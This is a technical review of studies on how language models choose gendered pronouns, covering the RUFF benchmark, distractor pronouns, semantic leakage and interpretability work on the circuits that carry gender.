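The first pronoun in a RUFF item is always the correct one. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always choosing the first pronoun, without connecting any pronoun to any person. The table shows how this rule and three others would score on the English items.

| Rule | No distractor | One distractor | Two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the first pronoun | 100% | 100% | 100% |
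| Use the latest pronoun | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use the most frequent pronoun | 100% | tie | 0% |
| Always use "he" | 25% | 25% | 25% |

High accuracy without distractors is weak evidence that a model tracks people, because the model can score well by repeating the pronoun already in the text. Low accuracy with distractors is good evidence that something has gone wrong. High accuracy with distractors, such as MosaicBERT's 87 percent, is harder to interpret, because a model that prefers the first pronoun would also score well.

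It would help to pair each item with a version that puts the sentence about the taxpayer before the one about the accountant. The first-pronoun rule would give the right answer for one version and the latest-pronoun rule for the other, so neither rule would get both right in any pair. Gautam and colleagues say that their templates allow other orders, and they warn against using RUFF for training or as examples in a prompt, because a model could learn the position rule. As in WinoPron, word associations such as "janitor" and "mop" may also reveal whom the blank refers to.

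It is also unclear how far the errors carry over to natural prose. Few writers would describe an accountant's lunch, a taxpayer's sleep and then the accountant's fees in three consecutive sentences. *ProText* has 640 texts that are more natural, written by a hundred people, and models rarely got a stated gender wrong in them. But each text centres on one person, so that result is more comparable to results on RUFF without distractors than with them.

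Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, give more reason to doubt that the models simply lose track. They tested models and 48 people on natural-sounding stories. A model with 410 million parameters already matched the people at following where things are and how they change, and current models did far better. The stories didn't test pronouns, so a model could still track who is where correctly and pick the wrong pronoun.

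Models may also avoid the problem when they write freely. In *Agree to Disagree*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had six models continue RUFF items and similar texts, and found that the models often repeated the occupation instead of using a pronoun. They also noticed, without counting the cases, that models tended to give a second person the same pronoun as the first, so a "she" doctor would talk to a "she" patient. A model that writes this way seldom creates the situation that RUFF tests, but it can't avoid that situation when it has to summarize or continue someone else's text about two people with different pronouns.

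## Irrelevant pronouns and gendered words elsewhere in the prompt

RUFF tests whether another person's pronoun can displace the one the text has already given for someone. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of another person's pronoun when the text never gives the gender of the person being referred to. They built their items from WinoPron's paired sentences, which begin the same way but use the pronoun for different people. A model had to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for one sentence, and the researchers could put the other sentence before it as context.

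One item asks for the missing pronoun in "The technician told the customer ___ could pay in cash", which has to be the customer's. It comes in four versions:

| Version | What comes before the sentence with the blank |
| --- | --- |
| No context | Nothing |
| Feminine | "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair." |
| Masculine | "The technician told the customer he had finished the repair." |
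| Unrelated | "The sky is blue." or "North is south." |

The technician's pronoun is an irrelevant cue here. The roles are reversed in the item about the mechanic who completed the repair, where the blank refers to the mechanic and the added sentence gives the customer a pronoun.

The five models were GPT-OSS-20B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all instruction-tuned. Without context, Phi-4, Gemma and Qwen leaned masculine, Llama leaned slightly feminine and GPT-OSS-20B leaned neither way. Adding a pronoun made every model more likely to repeat it. Feminine pronouns had the larger effect in every model. Masculine pronouns lowered the share of feminine answers only slightly in most models, but a lot in GPT-OSS-20B. However, Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to give the second person the opposite gender.

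Some of the difference between the effects of "he" and "she" may come from how often the models answered "she" to begin with. Suppose a model answers "she" 20 percent of the time, and either pronoun shifts its log-odds by 1. A feminine pronoun then raises the share to about 40 percent, but a masculine one lowers it only to about 8 percent, because the same shift in log-odds changes a percentage less as it nears zero. This could apply to the three models with a masculine lean, but it doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-20B and Llama also reacted more to "she".

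Unrelated sentences like "The sky is blue" had much less effect overall than pronoun sentences. Llama was an exception. Its answers to individual items did not consistently change more with a pronoun sentence than with an unrelated one, so some of the change seems to come from adding any sentence at all.

### Correlations with stereotypes

Stereotype ratings were available for the person in 279 of the 360 sentences. Without context, the share of feminine answers correlated with these ratings in every model except Gemma. When a sentence containing a pronoun came first, only Llama's correlation after a masculine pronoun remained significant, and it was weaker than before.

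Kumar and colleagues also ranked prompt features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. Without context, the role's stereotype was somewhat informative, but generally much less so than the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns. After a pronoun sentence, the other person's pronoun was the most informative feature in most models, by a wide margin in GPT-OSS-20B. It was more informative than the stereotype even in Llama, where its effect was weakest.

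This ranking depends on the test items as well as the models, because a feature can only be informative if it varies. Half of the pronoun sentences used "he" and half used "she", so the pronoun varied as much as a feature with two values can. The stereotypes depended on the roles, and half of those were roles like "customer", many of which probably have no strong gender stereotype. A test with only mechanics and nurses would have given stereotypes more chance to matter. The other person's pronoun therefore mattered more on these sentences, but it may not always outweigh a stereotype.

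### Hidden or missing associations

Kumar and colleagues infer that the models' reliance on stereotypes may be shallow, since an irrelevant pronoun overrides it so easily. That is fair if "shallow" means that other cues can override the association. But the vanishing correlations don't show that the association is gone, because a strong cue can hide it without changing it. In the invented numbers below, another person's "she" adds 3 to the log-odds for every profession. The shares are for the experiment's temperature of 0.5, which doubles the log-odds.

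| | Mechanic | Nurse | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds of "she", no context | −1.1 | +1.1 | 2.2 |
| Log-odds after another person's "she" | +1.9 | +4.1 | 2.2 |
| Share of "she", no context | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Share after another person's "she" | 97.8% | 99.97% | about 2 points |

The stored association is equally strong in both conditions. But in 200 answers, the minimum that Kumar and colleagues collected for each setting, the mechanic would be "he" about four times and the nurse probably never. For two roles with milder stereotypes, sampling noise would hide both the difference and the correlation.

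Llama fits this explanation, since it reacted least to the added pronoun and kept the only significant correlation. The masculine condition fits less well. In most models, a masculine pronoun changed the overall share of feminine answers only slightly, so the answers can't all have been pushed to one end of the scale, yet the correlations still mostly disappeared. The pronoun's effect may vary a lot from sentence to sentence, which would obscure the link to stereotypes without removing it. Or the models may use the stereotype less when they have another cue. The design also allows the researchers to record the probabilities behind the answers, which could help decide between these explanations. If the log-odds rise just as steeply with the stereotype ratings after a pronoun sentence as without one, the association is still there.

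*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) offers a loose parallel. Telling models to avoid a concept eliminated nearly all explicit mentions of it, but their text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. An instruction to avoid a concept is different from a competing pronoun, but the result shows that an association can still affect the output when the most obvious measure no longer detects it.

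### Other reasons for copying the pronoun

The models may also have linked the blank to the wrong person. When Kumar and colleagues asked them directly which of the two roles the blank referred to, the models chose correctly in only 45 to 74 percent of cases, and guessing would give 50. If a model links "could pay in cash" to the technician, and the text calls the technician "she", then "she" is a reasonable completion, even though the blank refers to the customer. Kumar and colleagues describe the behavior as a tendency to conflate the two people. Checking whether the shift remains on items where the model identifies the right person could separate this error from a true effect of an irrelevant cue.

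The wording also encourages copying. The added sentence and the test sentence both begin "The technician told the customer", and the added sentence continues with "she". Language models are good at continuing a repeated passage the way it went before, whatever the passage is about. RUFF's distractors don't repeat the opening of the final sentence, so they provide better evidence that another person's pronoun interferes even without repetition. Rewording the added sentence in this test would show how much of the shift depends on the repetition.

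The forced choice matters too, because a person who had to choose "he" or "she" for a customer, with no evidence and no option to write "they", might also match the nearest pronoun. Kumar and colleagues did not test people, and they list a human baseline as future work. The near-perfect human results on RUFF can't serve as that baseline, because the text there states the right pronoun.

The other person's pronoun may even be weak evidence. Men and women are not spread evenly over workplaces and social groups, so two people in the same scene may be slightly more likely than chance to share a gender. An ideal reasoner could therefore give the technician's "she" a little weight, but the models give it a lot, often more than they give the stereotype of the customer or mechanic.

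All five models have fewer than 25 billion parameters, and four of them ran in a compressed four-bit format, which saves memory but can change a model's outputs. Gemma ran without compression and also repeated the added pronoun, so compression can't fully explain the repetition. Whether the largest current models behave this way is an open question.

### Is it one bias that shifts?

Kumar and colleagues used Contextuality-by-Default, a method with roots in quantum physics, to test whether a "she" that refers to another person does something more complicated than raise the share of feminine answers by a predictable amount. Researchers could measure a predictable shift once and correct for it. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) explain in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* that the method uses only classical probability theory, so applying it to a language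 model doesn't imply that the model has quantum properties.

The method is to ask two questions in both orders. Here the questions are which pronoun the technician gets and which the customer gets.

1. For each order, find how often the technician is "she", how often the customer is "she", and how often their pronouns differ.
2. Find how far each person's share of "she" moves between the two orders, and add the two movements together.
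3. Find how far the rate of differing pronouns moves.
4. Call the pair contextual if the movement in step 3 is larger than the sum in step 2.

The last step follows because, if two pronouns match in one order and differ in the other, at least one of them must have changed. Suppose that the technician's share of "she" moves by 20 points and the customer's by 10. Changing 20 percent of the technician's answers and 10 percent of the customer's can produce those shifts, and would turn at most 30 percent of pairs from matching to differing. If the rate of differing pronouns moves by more than 30 points, more answers must have changed, with some changes in opposite directions cancelling out in the shares.

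The next table gives one invented set of results for the first order and two for the second.

| | Technician first | Customer first, case 1 | Customer first, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both "she" | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Both "he" | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Technician "she", customer "he" | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Technician "he", customer "she" | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Technician "she" in total | 50% | 70% | 50% |
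| Customer "she" in total | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Pronouns differ | 20% | 30% | 40% |

In case 1, the two shares change by a combined 30 points and the rate of differing pronouns changes by 10, so the order could simply be shifting each answer. In case 2, neither share changes but the pronouns differ twice as often, so that pair is contextual.

Opinion polls usually resemble case 1. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore. Clinton's rating was 50 percent when the question about him came first and 57 percent when it came second, while Gore's was 68 percent when his came first and 60 percent when it came second. But the share of people who judged the two men differently was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 percent. *Is there contextuality in behavioral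 and social systems?* (Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala, 2015) applied the criterion to 73 polls and found no convincing case of contextuality. Six polls exceeded the limit, but five of these were within sampling error, and one exception among 73 polls is not surprising.

The language models exceeded the limit much more often. The table shows the share of the 180 sentence pairs that were contextual, next to each model's accuracy when asked whom the blank refers to.

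| Model | Contextual pairs | Names the right person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that in these pairs a model constructs the bias anew in each setting, rather than having a stable bias that context shifts. They also say that simple repetition of the pronoun can't explain the result.

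The second claim is true only if the repetition is equally strong in both orders. Kang proves that a process which copies the first answer at the same rate in both orders leaves the rate of disagreement unchanged, so it always passes the test. If the copying rates differ, then

change in the rate of disagreement = (copying rate in one order − copying rate in the other) × S

where S is how often the two answers would differ if they were independent. Case 2 is an example. Suppose that the model copies the first pronoun 60 percent of the time when the technician comes first and 20 percent when the customer does, and otherwise tosses a coin. The pronouns then differ in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of cases in one order and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent in the other. This produces a contextual pair from nothing but copying, and the default, a coin toss, is the same in both orders. A fixed default is therefore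 compatible with the result that Kumar and colleagues take as evidence against one.

Uneven copying is quite plausible here, because the two sentences end differently and one may make it clearer whom the blank refers to. It could also explain why, in the table, the models that are better at naming the right person have more contextual pairs. A model that never tells the two people apart would copy equally in both orders and pass, while a model that tells them apart in only one of the sentences would fail. With only five models, this explanation is a guess.

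The percentages also depend on details of the procedure. A pair counted as contextual if it exceeded the limit with either order of the answer options. For GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of pairs did so when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, but only 3 percent when it listed the feminine one first. Qwen showed the opposite pattern. The number of contextual pairs in GPT-OSS-20B also rose with the temperature, and the contextual pairs mostly differed between models. Any value above zero meets the criterion, so sampling error may account for some pairs, as it probably did in the polls.

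The formula for agreement between the two pronouns has a further problem, at least as one version of the paper prints it. Dzhafarov and colleagues use the probability that two answers occur together, but the printed formula multiplies the answers' separate probabilities. This treats the answers as independent, and independent answers can never exceed the limit. Kumar and colleagues found many pairs that exceeded it, so they presumably calculated something else. It remains unclear how they weighted the first pronoun, which they wrote into the prompt instead of letting the model choose it.

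In contrast, Kang found that none of 18 pairs of survey questions was clearly contextual in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba. However, the model was almost certain of its answers to 17 of the pairs, and near-certain answers provide little information for such a test. Swapping the answer letters also changed the verdict on whether disagreement stayed constant for four of the 13 pairs that used A and B.

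Basieva and colleagues found contextuality in human choices in a series of crowdsourced experiments, and point out that even very simple psychological models can produce it, so it is not a sign of something bizarre. The pronoun results show that a single correction for context won't work, because the effect of another person's pronoun varies with the sentence, the order and even the list of options. The models may still have a stable association between roles and genders.

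### Semantic leakage

Words other than pronouns can also carry gender. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic leakage, in which words in a prompt can influence parts of the answer they have no bearing on. Given the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". In another completion, a man who liked koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favorite food.

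The Leak-Rate measures leakage by comparing the answer to each prompt with the answer to a control prompt that leaves out the word in question, such as "His favorite food is" for a prompt that mentions koalas. Software determines which answer is closer in meaning to the word. The score is the percentage of cases in which the answer to the full prompt is closer, with ties counting as half, so a model without leakage should score about 50. All 13 GPT and Llama models scored higher than that on the 109 prompts, and GPT-4o scored between 70 and 85, depending on the software. The score reflects how often an answer moves toward the word but not how far, so a slight change counts as much as a large one.

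Gonen and colleagues suspect that much of the known gender bias in language models is leakage of this kind, such as when a model completes "She works at the hospital as a" with "nurse" but completes the same opening with "He" as "doctor". *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025), which tested smaller models, also traces leakage to associations that models learn in training. Asking a model to keep a word out of its text doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models always avoided the secret word, but its theme still showed up in their writing.

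The school bus answer could also be a reasonable inference about one man, since someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* by giving the preference to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They used nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine still had Leak-Rates well above 50, and four leaked more when the two sentences were about different people. Inferences about one person can't be the only cause, since the prompt gives no information about what Michael likes.

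### Walking past a cosmetics store

The same researchers then tested whether words with a gender stereotype leak in this way. They collected 124 stereotyped concepts from six areas, including shops, sports, school subjects and occupations, and wrote two kinds of prompt for each. In the direct version, a person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the indirect version, the concept is only nearby, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The model had to give the person's likely gender.

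For concepts that people associate with women, the indirect version raised the share of female answers from 14.2 percent in the control prompts to 34.8 percent. Across all concepts, male and female, the shift toward the stereotype was 73 percent as large as in the direct version.

Asking about gender might itself prompt a model to look for clues, so the researchers also gave the four base models just the first sentence, without any question, and measured the probabilities of words like "She" and "He" as the next word. On average, the log-odds moved toward the stereotype by 0.81 in the direct version, where the person shops at the store, and by 0.66 in the indirect version, where the person walks past it. For a model that starts from an even split, these shifts would raise the probability of the stereotyped pronoun to about 69 and 66 percent, a surprisingly small difference.

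The averages hide a difference between female and male concepts. In the table, positive numbers are shifts toward "she" relative to the control.

| Base model | Female concept, direct | Female concept, indirect | Male concept, direct | Male concept, indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.30 | +0.94 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.27 | +0.88 | −0.24 | −0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.23 | +1.02 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
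| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.19 | +0.81 | −0.22 | −0.08 |

The controls may partly explain why female concepts seem to affect the models much more than male ones. The control for walking past a cosmetics store is "Someone was walking down the street", which doesn't mention a store. To check for such mismatches, Chen, West and Gonen included 21 neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop. These also moved the models slightly toward "she" in the indirect version, by 0.11 to 0.23. In Mistral the shift was 0.23, and subtracting it leaves +0.79 for female concepts and −0.78 for male ones, which are almost equal in size. The same correction nearly balances the direct results for Llama 3.2 3B, where the neutral shift was 0.48. It doesn't help with Qwen's direct results, where the neutral concepts moved the model slightly toward "he".

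An offset of this kind cancels out of the averages of 0.81 and 0.66 because they combine shifts in both directions. But the rise from 14.2 to 34.8 percent involves only female concepts, so some of it may come from the controls.

Some of the indirect prompts also contain a little real evidence about the person's gender. Each type of concept had four indirect templates, and one for shops was "Someone saw an online ad for" the store. Advertisers target their customers, so a person who sees an ad for a cosmetics store is probably more likely than average to be a woman. Another template, in which someone waits for a bus in front of the store, is a better test. Results for each template would show how much this matters.

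For occupations, the direct prompts include "Someone works as a nurse" and the indirect ones "Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse". This comparison is the closest to the question of whether models associate gender with profession words, but Chen, West and Gonen report only results that combine occupations with the other five areas. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect for occupations alone, since the log-odds moved in the stereotyped direction for 119 of the 124 concepts in the indirect version, but the size of that effect is unknown. A friend's profession also gives some information about a person's gender, because people's friends are more often of their own gender.

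### A stored association that belongs to nobody

In the cosmetics store result, the mere presence of the store in the text is enough to trigger a link between cosmetics and women that the model must have learned in training. The two simplest accounts of a wrong or unjustified pronoun don't explain this result. In one, the model has learned that mechanics are usually men and applies this to the mechanic in the sentence. But the person walking past the store has no profession or described interest in cosmetics to which such an association could apply. In the other, the model repeats a gendered word from the context, as it may do with the technician's "she", but the sentence about the store contains no gendered word.

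In the log-odds accounts, the effect of an irrelevant cue can therefore be a stored association. This affects any test sentence with two professions. In the invented sentence "The lawyer told the midwife that ___ had won the case", the blank refers to the lawyer, but "midwife" may still make "she" more likely. A researcher could measure this effect directly by replacing "midwife" with "soldier" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the answer changed, it would be wrong to attribute the model's whole gender preference to the word "lawyer", as researchers usually do, and a model might seem to have no default gender for lawyers only because the other profession in the sentence offsets it.

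## What carries the gender inside the model

Replacing "midwife" with "soldier" can show that a word in the text affects a pronoun, but not how the effect travels through the model. To find that out, researchers change the model's internal state instead of its input. The basic method, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Run the model on one input, such as "The nurse said that", and record the probabilities of "he" and "she".
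2. Run it on a second input, such as "The man said that", and save its activations, the numbers that its parts compute along the way.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite the activations of one part with those from the second run.
4. Check whether the pronoun probabilities move toward those of the second run.

If they do, that part carries something that affects the pronoun. This is better evidence than finding gender information in a part, because a model may hold information that it never uses in its answer.

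*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In its worked example, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" lowers the probability of "she" from 22.4 to 2.4 percent and raises that of "he" from 3.1 to 31.5 percent. The log-odds of "she" over "he" therefore fall from about +2.0 to −2.6. Patching one part of the model shows how much of this fall passes through that part.

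The neurons with the strongest effects were at the very start of the network, in the embedding of the profession word and the first layer, so the link between "nurse" and women seems to be present almost as soon as the model processes the word. Vig and colleagues patched attention heads instead of neurons on WinoBias sentences, where the model has to connect a pronoun with one of two people. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers.

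Changing "nurse" to "man" in the second input removes a stereotype but also states a gender, so patching may pick out parts of the model that handle stated gender as well as parts that handle stereotypes. Researchers still use such pairs. For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026) contrasts "The photographer wished that" with "The man wished that".

### How stable the circuits are

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, got a cleaner contrast by replacing each profession with "broadcaster", for which the models' predictions were the most neutral. They also used a fast approximation to estimate the effect of patching each connection between the models' parts. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behavior.

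In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, a small share of the connections accounted for most of the measured bias. But training the models further changed which connections mattered, even when the training text was Shakespeare.

That result comes from prompts about nationality, such as "Afghan people are so", not professions. For gender, Chandna and colleagues compared "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" with "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", and found that the important connections overlapped substantially. Their evidence that gender circuits are unstable is therefore weaker than their general conclusion suggests. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) also found in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* that circuits changed with further training in models including Llama-3 8B, but they studied bias between "us" and "them".

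The circuits are also used for other tasks. Disrupting the connections that mattered most for gender reduced Llama-2's bias by 25 to 29 percent, but made the model 6 to 7 percent worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical. In GPT-2 Large, the bias fell by only 1 to 3 percent, while the grammar score fell by 6 to 10 percent.

### Three candidate mechanisms

Neither study tested what happens when a stated pronoun, a stereotype and another person's pronoun all compete. Trinley and colleagues did this with RUFF items that have at most one distractor. They looked for three mechanisms:

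- Binding: the model stores the technician and the stated pronoun as a unit, and retrieves the pronoun when the text mentions the technician again.
- Recency: the model repeats the latest pronoun, whoever it refers to.
- Stereotype: the model uses the pronoun that it would choose for the profession without any context.

Trinley and colleagues used the ten instruction-tuned models from their accuracy test, which have 1 to 72 billion parameters. None was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers. Reasoning models make different mistakes on this task, and the researchers say these models may use different mechanisms.

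The researchers built three datasets of 14,400 examples. Each example has a base text, which the model has to complete, and a source text, from which the researchers copy part of the internal state. In a typical base text, the technician is "they" and the customer is "she", while the stereotype is "he". In each dataset, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun after the copying and the third predicts another:

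| Mechanism the dataset isolates | Binding predicts | Recency predicts | Stereotype predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotype | she | she | he |
| Recency | he | she | he |
| Binding | she | he | he |

The recency predictions in the last two rows don't match the printed source texts. Those texts mention only the technician, so their latest pronoun is the technician's, but the predicted pronoun is the customer's, from the base text. If the rest of the data follow these examples, a model that already repeats the customer's pronoun could score well on recency even if the copying changed nothing.

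### Searching for a subspace

A model may store a concept like "the technician's pronoun" in a combination of many numbers rather than in a single neuron. Suppose that a model's state is just two numbers, and that their sum carries the pronoun. The base state is (4, 2), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2. The source state is (1, 1), with a sum of 2. Copying only the source's sum into the base state gives (2, 0), which keeps the base's difference of 2. Copying either number on its own would have changed both the sum and the difference.

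Real states have thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations matter. Trinley and colleagues used a method called Boundless Distributed Alignment Search to look for them:

1. Take the model's state in one layer, at the position where it is about to answer, for both the base and the source text.
2. Rotate both states, which re-expresses them as new combinations of the same numbers.
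3. Copy some of these combinations, called a subspace, from the source to the base.
4. Rotate back, let the model finish, and compare its pronoun with the one that the mechanism predicts.
5. Adjust the rotation and the size of the subspace to make the two agree more often, and repeat.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they agree. The next table gives the best value in any layer. A random choice among three pronouns would score about 0.33.

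| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

All three mechanisms score well above chance in all six models, which is some evidence that each can affect the answer. But binding could score high for another reason. In the printed source texts, binding predicts the correct pronoun, which models usually give when there is no distractor. A subspace that carried only the final answer would therefore pass the test for binding, however the model reached that answer.

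The stereotype score has a different weakness. Trinley and colleagues define the stereotype as the pronoun a model chooses without context, and in some models that choice hardly depends on the profession. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60 professions, Qwen2.5-7B chose "he" for all except nurse, and OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for all but five. In these models, the "stereotype" is mostly a general default, not a link between a profession and a gender. Qwen's 0.84 therefore doesn't show that a subspace in the model stores which jobs are male or female. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B provide better evidence because their choices vary much more between professions.

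### Overlap between stated and stereotyped gender

To see whether the three subspaces are distinct, Trinley and colleagues froze each one and tested it on all three datasets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspaces for binding and stereotype scored 0.94 and 0.81 on the dataset that isolates the stereotype, but 0.32 to 0.39 on the others. The subspace for recency scored 0.53 on that dataset and 0.90 and 0.78 on the others. In the other models too, the binding and stereotype subspaces tended to score high and low on the same datasets. Trinley and colleagues say these two overlap, although they also describe all three as separable. The results fit two subspaces, one tied to the profession and one to the latest pronoun, better than three.

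Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, found a similar overlap with different methods. They compared stereotyped gender, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't she", with factual gender, as in "The woman is nice, isn't she". The circuit they identified in Llama-3.1-8B for predicting gender from a stereotype worked just as well as the full model when the prompt contained a pronoun instead.

They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average probabilities of the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word like "they" or "person".

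| | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped prompts, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped prompts, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
| Factual prompts, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual prompts, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The expected gender lost more probability on the stereotyped prompts than on the factual ones, as it would if debiasing had worked, but most of the loss went to neutral words. Without those words, the expected gender's share fell from 70 to 66 percent on the stereotyped prompts and from 93 to 87 percent on the factual ones. In choosing between "he" and "she", the model became slightly less stereotyped, but it also became worse, by at least as much, at using "she" for a woman. A test with only stereotyped prompts would have missed this damage.

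The overlap makes it harder to delete a stereotype from a model. The model may still process stereotypes and facts differently, since the same neurons can carry both at different strengths. Before the neurons were switched off, factual prompts gave the expected gender a much larger lead than stereotyped prompts did.

### Adding the mechanisms together

Trinley and colleagues also asked how the mechanisms combine. Their formula gives each pronoun a score:

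score of a pronoun = w(binding), if binding predicts it
+ w(recency, pronoun), if recency predicts it
+ w(stereotype, pronoun), if the stereotype predicts it

Binding has one weight, whichever pronoun it predicts. Recency and stereotype each have three, one for every pronoun. The probability of a pronoun is e raised to its score, divided by the total for all three pronouns. Here is the calculation for a case in which the mechanisms disagree, with invented weights:

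| Pronoun | Predicted by | Score | e to the score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They | Binding | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14% |
| She | Recency | 2 | 7.39 | 63% |
| He | Stereotype | 1 | 2.72 | 23% |

The model would most often repeat the customer's "she", although the technician's pronoun is "they". If the stereotypical pronoun were also "she", with the same weight of 1, the score of "she" would be 3 and its probability 88 percent. The accounts in log-odds use the same arithmetic, because the log-odds of "she" against "he" are the difference between their scores.

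According to Trinley and colleagues, the formula predicts "91-99.5% of model behaviour". This figure is a Jensen–Shannon similarity, which measures how closely the predicted probabilities match the measured ones, with 1 for a perfect match. It is not the share of answers the formula gets right. With only three options, even poor predictions can score high. Against the probabilities in the table above, a formula that always gave each pronoun one third would have a similarity of about 0.93 (using base-2 logarithms, for a scale of 0 to 1). If a model gives "she" 45 percent, "he" 35 percent and "they" 20 percent, a formula that swaps the first two picks the wrong pronoun but has a similarity of 0.99.

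Trinley and colleagues also measured the probabilities outside ordinary use, in runs where they had replaced the model's whole state in one layer with the state from the source text. A good fit therefore shows that the formula describes these patched runs.

It also matters how well simpler formulas do. The table compares the full formula with versions that contain only one mechanism.

| Similarity | All three | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
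| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

In most models, a formula with only one mechanism scores almost as well as the full formula. The clearest reason for caution about these scores is OLMo-2-1B, where the stereotype-only formula scores 0.991 even though it gives the same three probabilities for every text. That model's stereotype is "he" for every profession, so the formula's output doesn't depend on the technician, the customer or either of their pronouns.

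Trinley and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that binding contributes little or even adds noise. The comparison is unequal because binding has one weight and the others have three each. The extra weights can absorb a general preference for one pronoun, which has nothing to do with either mechanism. The idea that binding adds noise comes from models like OLMo-2-13B, where removing it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. But setting binding's weight to zero turns the full formula into the smaller one, so with the best possible weights the full formula must fit the same data at least as well. The difference must come from imperfect fitting or from testing on new data, and is weak evidence about how the model works.

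Qwen2.5-7B provides the strongest evidence for a mixture of mechanisms. No single mechanism gets above 0.870 in this model, while the full formula reaches 0.915. This supports the modest claim that more than one source affects the pronoun, which the models' errors on RUFF had already suggested.

### Two copying routes

In the last experiment, Trinley and colleagues looked for the attention heads that bring a pronoun to the blank. They built on earlier work distinguishing heads that copy an exact piece of text from heads that copy a whole concept. They hypothesized that recency uses the first kind, while binding and stereotype share the second because both retrieve a pronoun through the profession.

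The researchers wrote each text in two orders, with either the technician or the customer first, and patched one head at a time from one order into the other. They classed heads that made the technician's pronoun more likely as concept heads, and heads that made the customer's pronoun more likely as token heads. They then switched off the top-ranked heads together on 50 new texts.

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
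| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% → 96% | 21 | 48% → 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% → 16% | 72 | 80% → 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% → 16% | 41 | 34% → 8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% → 70% | 61 | 68% → 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% → 86% | 49 | 80% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% → 30% | 1 | 46% → 90% |

The concept heads clearly matter in the two smaller OLMo models and in Qwen. Removing the same number of random heads lowered these models' scores by at most 7 points. As with the translation heads, a small part of the network accounts for much of the ability to use a stated pronoun. Llama is an exception, because removing its concept heads caused only a small loss, no larger than the loss from removing random heads.

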